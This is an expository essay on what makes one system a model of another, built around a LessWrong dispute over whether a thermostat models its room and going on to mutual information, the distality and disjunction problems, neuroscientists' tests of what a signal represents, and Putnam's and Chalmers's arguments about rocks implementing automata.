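# When one system is a model of another: specific correspondence, trivial correlation and inference

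## The thermostat dispute and the terms it needs

A model is a system whose states correspond to the states of another system, its target, in a way that lets someone learn about the target by examining the model. Engineers put a small wing in a wind tunnel to learn about a large one, and meteorologists run equations on a computer to predict tomorrow's weather. The people who built these models can say what each part stands for. It is harder to tell whether an animal's brain or a neural network trained on data is a model, because neither comes with a list of what its parts stand for. Its internal quantities vary with things outside it, but so do those of nearly every physical object. People disagree about where to draw the line between a model and a mere correlation, and the household thermostat is simple enough to illustrate the dispute.

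A mechanical room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip's curvature changes with temperature. At a certain curvature, the strip closes a switch that turns on the heating. If the switch closes at 20 degrees and opens at 21, the room will stay close to that range on a cold day, even if the sun is coming through the window or somebody has left a door ajar. The thermostat has no sensor for the sun or the door. The dispute is over whether it nevertheless contains a model of the room.

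### Two definitions of a model

Richard Kennaway, who had written a simulated walking robot that runs on controllers hardly more complicated than a thermostat, argued in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about human rationality, that it does not. His general claim was that a controller can hold a variable at a chosen value without a model of the process it acts on, without measuring the disturbances and without predicting anything. He allowed that engineers can build all of this into a controller. He denied that control requires it. By a model he meant something definite: signals inside the device that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. A car's cruise control, his other example, may follow a rule as simple as

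output = c × (r − p)

where p is the measured speed, r is the speed that the driver has chosen, and c is a constant that sets how hard the throttle responds to an error. Kennaway went through the terms and denied that any of them, or the equation that joins them, was the controller's model of anything.

Kennaway readily agreed that the Smith predictor, by contrast, contains a model. Engineers use this controller for processes that respond only after a long delay. It runs a simulation of the process alongside the real one and acts on the simulated result instead of waiting. The simulated input produces a simulated output much as the real input produces the real output.

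Another participant, SilasBarta, proposed a much weaker test, under which a controller has a model of its environment if and only if "there is mutual information between the controller and the environment". Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Equivalently, he said, someone who already has the controller needs a shorter message to describe its environment. The thermostat passes easily, because its sensor reading, corrected for lag and scale, describes the temperature of the room. He accepted part of Kennaway's point, agreeing that a controller can work while carrying no information about much of its surroundings, and that people overestimate how much it needs. He also denied that a model has to predict anything, since the person who reads it makes the prediction. A computer simulation of an aircraft is hardware with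 its switches in a certain state, and he held that it remains a model of the aircraft after somebody throws the computer away.

Kennaway answered that this was a different concept, which already had a good name. He cited five control textbooks in which a model is a component or an equation that reproduces the input-output behaviour of the process. When Vladimir Nesov, a third participant, complained that the word "corresponding" left the whole difficulty unexplained, Kennaway pointed towards isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping between two systems that preserves the relations among their parts. SilasBarta objected that working models are never that perfect, and that mutual information also covers imperfect ones. He is right about isomorphism, but mutual information is more general because it leaves out the relations among the parts, which were the whole of Kennaway's definition. Requiring an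 approximate structural match would meet the objection, though neither of them worked out such a requirement. SilasBarta later wrote that the mutual information had to be "nontrivial" but gave no test for that.

Nesov also remarked that under some interpretation even a rock models the universe. His more damaging point was that Kennaway's own definition seemed to count a thermometer as a model, since it has one signal that corresponds to one property. Kennaway partly conceded this, writing that one may consider the curvature of the bimetallic strip a model of temperature, "a trivial model with one variable and no other structure". By the same standard, the thermostat's internal set point models the position of the dial, the signal to the relay models the relay, and the relay models the heater. These models don't explain what the thermostat does, since a thermometer with the same strip has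 the same trivial model of temperature and controls nothing. The thermostat differs because it has a rule that turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Kennaway held that this rule is simply how the device behaves and does not map to anything outside it.

One of Kennaway's exercises for readers shows how limited even the trivial model is. Suppose a candle beside the thermostat keeps the strip 5 degrees warmer than the room. The strip still cycles between 20 and 21 degrees, but the room now stays between 15 and 16. The strip's curvature always depended on its own temperature, and it corresponded to the room's temperature only while nothing heated one separately from the other.

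The cruise control raises a different difficulty for SilasBarta. Suppose that the car's speed changes at the rate k × output + d, where k is the strength of the engine's effect and d is the push or drag of the hill. Once the speed has settled, its rate of change is zero, so the output must equal −d/k. The throttle setting then gives the effect of the slope exactly, up to a constant, although the device has no slope sensor. Kennaway reported a similar result in people. When a subject moves a mouse to hold a drifting mark in place on a screen, the mouse's position correlates at about −0.99 with a disturbance the subject cannot see, and hardly at all with the visible position of the mark. The throttle therefore models the hill under the mutual-information definition, but under Kennaway's it does so at most trivially, as one number that follows another, and the correspondence does not help explain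 how the controller works because it results from the controller's operation.

In a later discussion, Kennaway took it as plain that a keycard is not a model of the doors it opens, nor a password of the account it gives access to, nor an eye of the photons it responds to. Each of these carries information about the thing it goes with, so for anyone who shares this intuition, they count against SilasBarta's position. The eye is also a difficult example for Kennaway, because neighbouring receptors in the retina respond to light from neighbouring directions, so their signals relate to one another roughly as the light outside does. He admitted that he had no concise formula that would correctly separate models from non-models.

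### The designer's model and the device's

Several participants thought that Kennaway had left out the most important model, the one behind the design. Somebody had to know that the heating should come on when the room is cold, not when it is hot, and that the heater was powerful enough for the house. Somebody also had to choose the constant c to suit the engine. On this view, the device inherits what its designer knew. More specifically, one commenter said that the thermostat has a very simple model, namely the sign of the heater's effect on the room. If that sign were reversed, the device would drive the temperature away from the set point. Another commenter compared the thermostat to a person who meets a familiar situation and repeats an earlier decision without working it out again. The person's action still depends on the earlier reasoning, just as the device's behavior depends on its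 designer's reasoning.

Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model but denied that the device thereby gets one. The device's operation depends on what the designer put into it, not on how the designer arrived at the design. A thermostat that had come together by accident, with the same strip and switch, would heat the room just as well. He made the same distinction for evolution. Natural selection explains why mammals regulate their body temperature, but finding out how they do it requires examining the mammal. He also thought that "implicit" in this context meant "not", so that an "implicit model" was not a model.

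This seems right as advice on where to look, but one may still find a model there, because a designer can put one into a device. Kennaway's own robot calculates the positions of its feet from its joint angles and limb lengths, and he accepted this as a limited model of the robot's body. The same program simulates a wind that pushes on the robot, but the robot's controller has no variable for the wind, so he concluded that the robot has no model of it.

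Constants like c are harder to place. One participant defended talk of implicit models as a tool for repair: when a device misbehaves, work out what assumptions about the world would make its behaviour sensible, and compare them with the world. That is useful to an engineer, but the assumptions are not in general recoverable from the device alone. As a further commenter observed, the same linear controller can be the best possible one for several different problems. An observer can read an assumption about the engine and the hills out of c only after supplying others, about how the driver will change the set speed and what errors cost. The designer may have had those in mind, and the cruise control does not contain them. (Control theorists have also proved theorems to the effect that a good controller must have a model, under definitions of their own.)

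### Terms

A signal is a measurable internal quantity of a system, such as a voltage, the firing rate of a neuron, or the curvature of the thermostat's strip. A hidden variable is one that affects a system's inputs without being an input itself. For example, the slope of the road is hidden from the cruise control because it affects the speed the device measures, but the device doesn't measure the slope.

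For two variables X and Y, the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the variables were independent. Toss two fair coins separately and each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, which is just 1/2 × 1/2. Every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the coins share no information. Now glue them together so that they always show the same face. Two outcomes remain, each with probability 1/2, the ratio for each is 2, and the sum comes to 1 bit: a look at one coin removes all uncertainty about the other. If the glue is poor and the coins agree nine times in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits.

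Two coins that always show opposite faces also share 1 bit of mutual information, because mutual information depends on how reliably one coin's face predicts the other's, not on which faces go together. Mutual information is also symmetric, so if modelling required nothing else, the room would be a model of the thermostat.

A posterior is the probability distribution over a hidden variable given the inputs. Suppose a window is open on one evening in ten, and the room cools quickly on 80 per cent of those evenings and on 20 per cent of the others. An open window and quick cooling then occur together with probability 0.08, and a shut window and quick cooling with probability 0.18. When the room cools quickly, the posterior probability that the window is open is 0.08/0.26, or about 31 per cent, which an ordinary thermostat does not compute.

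People in machine learning also call any trained system a "model", so this report uses "network" for that sense. A neural network computes in stages called layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains, separately from the network, to predict some variable from the activations. If the probe reliably beats chance on new inputs, the activations carry mutual information about the variable. That would be enough to show that the network has a model of the variable by SilasBarta's definition, but not by Kennaway's.

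### Four candidate conditions

The keycard counts as a model if mutual information is enough, and the eye counts as one if a correspondence between signals and properties is enough. Four further conditions, alone or in combination, might classify the cases better.

Specificity requires a signal to respond to its supposed target and not to other variables that usually accompany the target. The strip fails this test for room temperature when the candle is beside it. Structural detail turns Kennaway's condition into a matter of degree. The more signals a system has whose relations match relations in the target, the fewer other things will fit those signals equally well. A system meets the condition of inference if it combines several inputs, or inputs over time, to estimate a variable that no single input reveals, which a keycard does not do. Judging from the temperature record whether a window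 is open would require this kind of inference.

The remaining condition is that the rest of the system acts on the signal and that the signal can be wrong about its target. The thermostat acts on its strip, and someone shivering in a room at 15 degrees may well feel that the strip is wrong about the room's temperature. But its state could equally be called a correct reading of the strip's own temperature. Choosing between the two descriptions requires an account of what makes the room, rather than the strip, the target.

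## Why correlation with a variable is not enough

A thermometer on the wall correlates with everything that warms or cools the room. Suppose the room's temperature T, measured as a deviation from its average, is the sum of four independent causes: the weather, the sun through the window, a heater on a timer, and the people in the room. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1, so T has variance 4. The thermometer's reading is T plus noise with variance 1, so the reading has variance 5.

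For variables like these, mutual information depends only on the correlation ρ between them:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ² is the share of one variable's variance that a linear prediction from the other accounts for. The sun accounts for 1/5 of the variance of the reading, so the reading carries −½ log₂(4/5) ≈ 0.16 bits of information about the sun, and the same amount about each of the other causes. T accounts for 4/5, so the reading carries about 1.16 bits about T. Under SilasBarta's definition, the thermometer is therefore a model of the temperature and also a poorer model of the timer and the occupants.

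Once we know T, the reading gives us no more information about the sun, which is a better reason to single out T than its higher figure. Among moments when T has the same value, the slight variation in the reading comes only from noise, which is unrelated to the sun. Statisticians say that T "screens off" the sun from the reading. The sun does not screen off T from the reading, because among moments with the same amount of sunshine, T still has variance 3 and the reading still carries ½ log₂(4), or 1 bit, of information about it.

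### The sensor's own temperature

Unfortunately, the same test ranks the sensor above the room. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a draught or a nearby candle making the sensor slightly warmer or cooler than the room, and the other half comes from the electronics. The sensor's own temperature S then has variance 4.5. The reading carries ½ log₂(5/0.5), or about 1.66 bits, about S, which is more than it carries about T. S also screens off T from the reading, but T does not screen off S, because when the room's temperature is held fixed, the reading still carries half a bit about the sensor's. Every reason for choosing T over the sun is therefore also a reason for choosing S over T. A voltage inside the instrument would score higher still, and the reading itself would score highest.

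This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than about Y. To see why, count the information that X and Y together give about Z in two different orders:

I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z | X)

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | Y) is the information X adds about Z once Y is known. Here X adds nothing, so that term is zero, and the last term cannot be negative. With the room as X, the sensor as Y and the reading as Z, the sum is 1.66 + 0 = 1.16 + 0.50. With the sun as X and the room as Y, it is 1.16 + 0 = 0.16 + 1.00. A search for the variable about which a signal carries most information will therefore move inwards along the causal chain, past the room.

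Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the variable people care about is usually distal (further away), while the statistics favour the proximal one at the sensor's surface. In the standard example, a dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes the belief that there is a dog, and the retinal pattern screens off the dog from the belief. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, allow that some beliefs may be about retinas, but reject any theory on which no belief is about the outside world. One possible solution is perceptual constancy, the ability to respond alike to one object across many retinal patterns.

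### Dretske's rule

Mutual information is an average over everything a channel might transmit. The philosopher Fred Dretske was interested in what a receiver can learn from a particular signal, and he pointed out that nobody can average the news of a grandmother's stroke with the news of a daughter's wedding. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) wrote that a signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

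Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make rain 0.91 probable and wind 0.91 probable, but the two together less than 0.9 probable. It would then carry the information that it was raining and the information that it was windy, but not the information that it was both. A lower threshold would also violate what he called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a probability of 0.91 at each step, the probability of A given C might be only about 0.83. Finally, he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary.

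Dretske requires the probabilities to come from a lawful dependence. His thermometer carried the information that his room was at 72°F but not that somebody else's was, even if it happened to be, because only a change in his own room would have changed the reading. This requirement rules out coincidences but not the sun or the sensor, which do affect the reading. The xerox principle makes the problem worse. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske accepted this and wrote that a signal's informational content is not unique. Mutual information favours the innermost link of the chain, whereas his rule can admit every link at once.

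One might object that real instruments have no probabilities of 1. Dretske replied that people always calculate an instrument's reliability against a background they treat as fixed, which he called the channel conditions. The spring of a voltmeter could break, but engineers do not count that possibility as noise. Dretske admitted that the choice of background is partly practical. That choice can determine whether an instrument carries information about something. A thermostat's strip can carry information about the room if the absence of candles is a channel condition, but not if candles are a real possibility.

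### Dogs, foxes and the risk of error

Beliefs and models can be false, but information in Dretske's sense cannot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this into the best-known objection to causal accounts of content, the disjunction problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a fox in poor light will also produce the state that occurs in a person's head when they see a dog. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox in poor light", and the person who sees the fox has made no mistake. Yet we want to say that the state means "dog" and that the person mistook the fox for one. Correlation cannot solve this problem, because the state correlates better with the disjunction than with dogs, and demanding a stricter correlation leaves fewer cases that can count as errors.

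The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises two difficulties for the obvious repair of counting only the causes that operate under good conditions, with decent light and a clear view. First, dogs produce retinal patterns in good light too, so the distality problem remains. Second, if only dogs in good light count, the state might mean "dog in good light".

Dretske relied on learning to explain how a response can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's answers until something in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later calls an airplane a bird, the response is false, because the structure developed to indicate birds. But an airplane shown during the lessons would presumably have had the same effect, so perhaps the structure was sensitive to birds or airplanes from the start. Dretske's treatment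 of another case makes it hard for him to dismiss this possibility. Everything that teaches a child the concept of water also contains oxygen atoms, but he argued that one can check whether the concept is of oxygen by testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen and are not water. That is a good test, but the airplane is a test of the same kind, and its result suggests that the first child's structure indicates birds or airplanes.

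Roche and Sober asked whether some cleverer use of probabilities could solve both problems. Under one rule, a state's content is the cause that is most probable given the state. Dan Lloyd's theory starts from this idea, as Aizawa (1994) describes it in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*. If distant foxes sometimes produce the state, "dog or distant fox" is more probable than "dog", so the rule selects the disjunction. The reverse rule selects the cause that makes the state most probable. If nine dogs in ten produce the state but only one distant fox in ten does, this rule selects "dog" over "dog or distant fox", because the probability of the state given the disjunction lies between those two figures. But the dog produces the state through a retinal pattern, which produces it at least as reliably as the dog does, so the distality problem returns. Roche and Sober examined 8 theories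 that use only causal and probabilistic relations, and 240 combinations of them. Some solved one problem and some the other, but none solved both. The result does not cover every conceivable theory of this type, but it suggests looking for something besides probabilities.

### What the frog's eye detects

The fox problem also arises for frogs. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve among dead insects but will leap at any small object that moves like a live insect, including a dangled scrap of meat. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects across the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. They described their method as finding the stimulus that excited a fibre most, then finding the aspect of it they could hold fixed while varying everything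 else with little effect on the response.

One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with curved edges, but not to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibres responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. They were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

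These controls rule out many rival targets, such as brightness, the background, and movement in general. They do not separate flies from other small dark things that move against a background, because the fibre responds to both. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the fibre's signal is wrong if it means "fly" but correct if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet is poor food.

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers reply that a signal's content depends on its function, which depends on natural selection. On this teleological view, frogs have the fibres because the fibres helped their ancestors catch flies. Responding to pellets didn't help those ancestors, so a response to a pellet is an error. A thermometer's function is easy to identify, since the manufacturer meant it to measure the temperature of rooms.

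In the ancestral pond, small dark moving things were mostly flies. A frog built to snap at flies and a frog built to snap at small dark moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring, so selection could not have distinguished them. The content could be food, because only food explains why snapping helped, but then snapping at a fly with no nutritional value would also be an error, although the eye cannot detect nutrition. The content could instead be the small dark moving thing, because the eye can tell it apart from the grass. This suits the physiologist better, but then snapping at something small and dark that isn't a fly is no longer an error, and the appeal to selection was supposed to explain why it is. One could also argue that selection favoured the detection of patterns on the retina, since the ancestors caught flies by means of those patterns,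 and this raises the distality problem again.

*Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, keeps the idea that functions depend on the past but argues that it is a mistake to base content on selection. It instead compares certain past probabilities and the fitness of certain ancestors. Any historical account still needs some past difference between flies and the things that resembled them. It can rule out pellets because they were absent in the past, but it does much less to rule out other descriptions that always applied to the same insects.

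### Varying the target and its companions separately

Neuroscientists seldom wait for this dispute to end before they decide what a cell responds to. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, collected the kinds of evidence that they use under four headings. Write s for the supposed target, r for the signal and n for some other variable. Also write H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, so that a fair coin has an entropy of 1. Three of the headings then have formulas:

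sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the target that the signal removes. Specificity is the share of the signal's variation that the target explains. Invariance is high if the other variable makes little difference to the signal when the target is fixed. Functionality requires later processes to use the signal.

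Their example is a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. Suppose half the apples in an orchard are ripe, 90 per cent of the ripe ones are red, and 90 per cent of the unripe ones are green. Suppose also that a brain signal actually tracks colour, and does so correctly 90 per cent of the time whether or not the apple is ripe. The signal then agrees with ripeness 82 per cent of the time, and its sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are both about 0.32. An experimenter who recorded only ripeness might well report a ripeness signal.

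A better experiment uses a variety that can be ripe while green, with equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and ripeness. Sensitivity to ripeness falls to zero, while sensitivity to colour is about 0.53. Invariance to ripeness is a perfect 1 if colour is the supposed target, but invariance to colour is only 0.47 if ripeness is. (The second figure is above zero because about half of the signal's variation is noise, which colour doesn't explain. A signal of pure noise would score 1, so invariance means little without sensitivity.) If the experimenter has only the orchard's apples, comparing the ripe green ones with the unripe green ones would also show no sensitivity to ripeness, provided there are enough ripe green apples.

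"Specificity" can mean responding to a target and not to the variables that usually accompany it. In that sense, it corresponds to sensitivity that remains when n is held constant, together with invariance. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, used the word in nearly that way. Its example is an animal's uncertainty about the orientation of a pattern. Uncertainty rises as contrast falls, so a signal for uncertainty should change with contrast. It should also reflect differences in uncertainty between images of equal contrast, which a signal that followed only contrast would not do.

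Holding other variables constant can also reveal a dependence that a simple correlation misses. Suppose a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the light's state alone gives no information about the position of either. But someone who knows the position of the upper switch can work out the position of the lower one from the light. Pohl and colleagues analyse a signal with this logic and conclude that it represents whether two variables differ, rather than either variable alone. A signal can therefore depend on a variable without correlating with it, and a nonzero correlation is not enough to show that the signal models the variable.

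Research on number is less tidy. Some cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond to how many dots are on a screen. More dots usually cover more of the screen, so experimenters have held density, shape and covered area constant, and the cells still responded to number. But Pohl and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment in humans in which the number an area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. Perhaps the region represents a mixture of number and size, or perhaps its cells respond specifically to number only when a task requires it. Both sides agree that varying the variables separately is the right test, but it can rule out only the correlated variables that someone thought to vary.

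It does not solve the distality problem either. H(r) is the same for all candidate targets of the same signal, so specificity ranks them by mutual information and the proximal one comes first. Sensitivity can rank them differently, because it divides by the target's own entropy, and a retina has vastly more possible states than the category "dog or not". But one can always define a cruder retinal variable, such as whether the image is of a kind that excites this cell, and the inequality applies to that. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make a similar complaint against theories of content modelled on neuroscientists' practice. They grant that such theories may capture how neuroscientists assign representations, but argue that the theories still assign targets at the wrong distance. This is often tolerable for an experimenter who wants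 to know whether a cell follows faces or merely brightness, since the tests can distinguish the two.

### The experimenter's background

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks researchers often read more into such measurements than they support. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that when researchers say neurons encode an experimental parameter, the code depends on details of the experiment that are not contained in the neurons' activity.

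The information that the thermometer's reading carries about the heater can change even when the thermometer does not. In the ordinary room, the reading carried 0.16 bits. In a laboratory with steady weather, drawn blinds and no visitors, it carries 0.5 bits, and if the variance of the heater's output there is raised from 1 to 15, it carries 2 bits. The experimenter can infer the heater's output from a reading because she knows how much the sun and the visitors contribute, which she cannot get from the reading. Brette makes the same objection more generally on his blog, where he argues that Shannon's measure makes sense for an observer who sees both ends of a channel, but that an organism has access to only one.

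This is a serious objection to taking a cell's response in one narrow experiment as its meaning. It has less force against the full set of tests, since a signal that stays the same across many backgrounds doesn't depend on knowing which background it is in. Some signals come close. Pohl and colleagues cite recordings from the primary visual cortex in which single cells responded differently at different contrasts, but the orientation of a pattern could still be read from the population whatever the contrast. An animal also need not calculate mutual information to profit from a correlation, any more than a thermostat does. It does need the correlation to hold where it lives, and an experiment that has fixed everything else cannot show that. (Probes trained on a neural network's activations face the same difficulty when the target has companions in the data.)

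### One signal for each variable

A commenter in the thermostat discussion proposed a test that would exclude the thermometer's accidental targets more directly: does the device contain independent internal correlates for the independent external variables that interest us? The thermometer fails this test for the sun, the heater and the rest because its single signal mixes all four. A device with a light meter on the window and an ammeter on the heater would pass for the sun and the heater.

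This improves on bare mutual information, but independence among the signals isn't enough. One signal could be the sun's contribution plus the heater's, and another the sun's minus the heater's. If the two contributions are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two signals are also independent of each other, yet each carries half a bit about the sun and half a bit about the heater. Excluding such signals requires a further condition, that each signal follows its own variable and stays the same when the others change, which is the invariance test again. It is not obvious that we should exclude them, because half the sum of the two signals is exactly the sun's contribution, so a device that holds both has lost no information.

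The proposal is also too broad. A bunch of keys satisfies it, because the teeth of each key match one lock and give no information about the others. The proposal gives no guidance either when the external variables depend on one another, as the temperatures of two adjoining rooms do when the door between them is open. Two thermometers will follow the two temperatures, but neither contains anything that corresponds to the door or to the way one room warms the other.

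## How detail in a description narrows the systems that fit it

A device that modelled the two adjoining rooms would need signals that affected each other as the rooms do, so that the signal for the warmer room raised the signal for the cooler one whenever the door was open. Far fewer devices do this than just track two temperatures. The size of the difference depends on how detailed the description is and how freely one may choose which part of the device stands for which part of the rooms.

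### Counting update rules

Suppose a system has three states and updates at every tick of a clock. Its update rule assigns a next state to each present state. There are three choices for each of the three states, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic rules. Two of these are full cycles, which pass through every state before returning to the start: 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1. A rule picked at random would be a full cycle about 7 per cent of the time, so finding one would not be very surprising.

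With ten states there are 10¹⁰ rules, of which 9! = 362,880 (about 0.004 per cent) are full cycles. Suppose the target is a bus that calls at ten stops on a circular route, and state 1 has to stand for the station, state 2 for the market, and so on. Only one of the 10¹⁰ rules steps through the states in the order the bus visits the stops, so this requirement amounts to log₂(10¹⁰), or 33.2, bits.

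If we can choose which state stands for which stop after looking at the system, every full cycle fits the description. There are 10! ways to assign ten stops to ten states, and ten of them fit any given cycle, because the bus can start anywhere. The freedom to relabel therefore removes log₂(10!/10) = log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, of the constraint and leaves a little under 15. The remaining constraint is still demanding, but more than half of the original came from the labels, so how much a detailed description constrains a system depends heavily on whether the mapping was fixed in advance.

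The mathematician Max Newman made a more drastic point of this kind in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but nothing else about the things in it or the relations between them. Newman objected that this would be hardly any knowledge at all, and Russell accepted the objection. In logic, a relation is any set of ordered pairs. A teacup, a river and the moon form nine ordered pairs, if we include the pair of each object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. For any pattern that three things can show, such as one coming before another and that one before the third, at least one of the 512 relations has it. So if we know only that some relation with a given pattern holds among the objects, we know only that there are three of them.

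The bus example avoids Newman's objection because a state counts as "next" only if the system really moves to it. If any set of pairs could count as "next", the remaining 15 bits would also be lost, and every system with ten states would fit the description. One can answer Newman by requiring a real relation, such as causation, but Russell could not do so while claiming to know only structure.

### Putnam's rock

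The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that requiring causal links between states does not much narrow the systems that fit a description either. He was arguing against functionalists who held that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. He claimed that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the successor of each. To implement an automaton, a system needs a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states under which each physical state causes one that maps to the right successor. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument's four steps in detail.

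1. An open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity reach it from some natural clock, and their effects on it keep changing.
2. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. By the first step, no two of these sets overlap.
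3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between A and B. Let A correspond to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.
4. Someone who knew the laws of nature and the conditions at the rock's boundary could deduce from its state in one minute what its state would be in the next. So its being in A causes it to go into B.

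The same recipe works for any other automaton, since one can always group the minutes differently. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label seven minutes with two letters, one for each possible sequence of seven letters. The rock only has to be in a different state each minute, because the order comes entirely from the labels.

Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state of a rock, because he doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish natural from unnatural states in a way that would support it.

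Putnam admitted that people cannot assign inputs and outputs so freely. For automata that have them, he made the weaker claim that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. This claim would still trouble his opponents, who thought that what happens between input and output matters to having a mind.

### Chalmers's two conditions

Chalmers objects first to the word "causes". If A causes B, the rock would have gone from A into B even if its surroundings had been slightly different, but Putnam's construction doesn't ensure this. A gust of wind at 12:01 might have sent the rock into a state in neither set. Putnam's observer can rule out the gust only by knowing the conditions at the rock's boundary throughout the second minute, which is too close to already knowing what state the rock will enter.

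An automaton's rule also covers states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose the rule for the alternating automaton includes the transitions C→D and D→C. A system that implements the rule must be one that would go into D if it were in C. No state of Putnam's rock corresponds to C or D. The rock matches a trace, the sequence of states in one run, and many different rules produce the same trace. Chalmers therefore requires a system to satisfy every transition in the rule, including those that never occur.

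He then shows that this counterfactual condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, we can match the clock's successive states to the automaton's. If this leaves out some state, such as C, we match C to the start of the clock's sequence with the dial at 2, and match the following ticks to the states that come after C. We repeat this with new dial settings until no states are left. Every counterfactual is then true, so a rock with a reliable clock inside it and a few marks on its surface would implement every automaton without inputs.

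The definition remains too permissive even when it includes inputs. Chalmers compares a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives with another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it enters a different physical state for every possible history of inputs. If we label each of these states with the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs, the first device implements the prime tester under the definition.

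His remedy is to make the automaton's state a list of components, each corresponding to its own physical region of the system. The rule determines each component's next value from the present values of the others, and the system has to obey it for every combination of values. Twenty components with two values each have more than a million combinations. One can no longer label whole states one at a time, because the label for one region's state has to work with every combination of states in the other nineteen.

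To fit the description, a system's separate parts have to affect one another as the automaton's rule requires. Suppose that each of three regions keeps its own record of the inputs. The first region's next state then depends only on its own record and the new input. If the rule makes the first component depend on the second, the first region will go into the wrong state for some combinations of states and inputs, however we label the records.

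### What the reply leaves open

A sufficiently wasteful system can still meet Chalmers's definition. Suppose that at each step every region stores a copy of the previous state of all the regions, plus the new input. Each region then holds enough information to be given any label, and the labels work for every combination. With three regions, the stored strings triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could do this, but he still sees a problem, because such a system would meet his definition without having the right sort of causal structure. He suggests that a uniform mechanism should underlie each transition, but admits that he does not know how to spell this out.

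The requirement of distinct regions may also be too strict. An ordinary computer moves a variable's value to wherever its memory has space, and we would still say that it implements the program. But if a component may be any function of the system's whole state, the condition becomes empty. Even for a system with no relevant internal parts, one could define "the first component" as whatever function of the total state gives the right values, and do the same for the others. Chalmers left open how far the requirement could be relaxed.

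His conditions also allow one system to implement several complicated automata at once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that this is true of the available theories of implementation in general, and sees it as a problem for the view that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. It is less of a problem for models. The same set of differential equations can describe a swinging weight and an electrical circuit, and nobody thinks a simulation of one is defective because it also fits the other. But a model's structure will often fit more than one candidate target.

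In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period. Chalmers had already granted that traces are easy to implement. He and Bishop disagree about whether transitions that never happen can matter to whether a system has a mind. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about whether blocking a connection in a part of the brain that was idle at the time would change the person's experience. Whatever the answer, counterfactuals are harder to do without in a model. People use a model of a bridge to find out what would happen under a load that the bridge has never carried, and a recording of one quiet afternoon on the bridge would not show that.

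### Charging for the mapping

Putnam's construction is also suspicious because its mapping takes a great deal of work to write down. One could account for this by comparing the shortest description of the target on its own with the shortest description for someone who already has the system, including the mapping in the second. The difference is what the system contributes. In the bus example, the exact rule saved 33.2 bits and specifying the choice of labels took 18.5, so the system contributes 14.7 bits.

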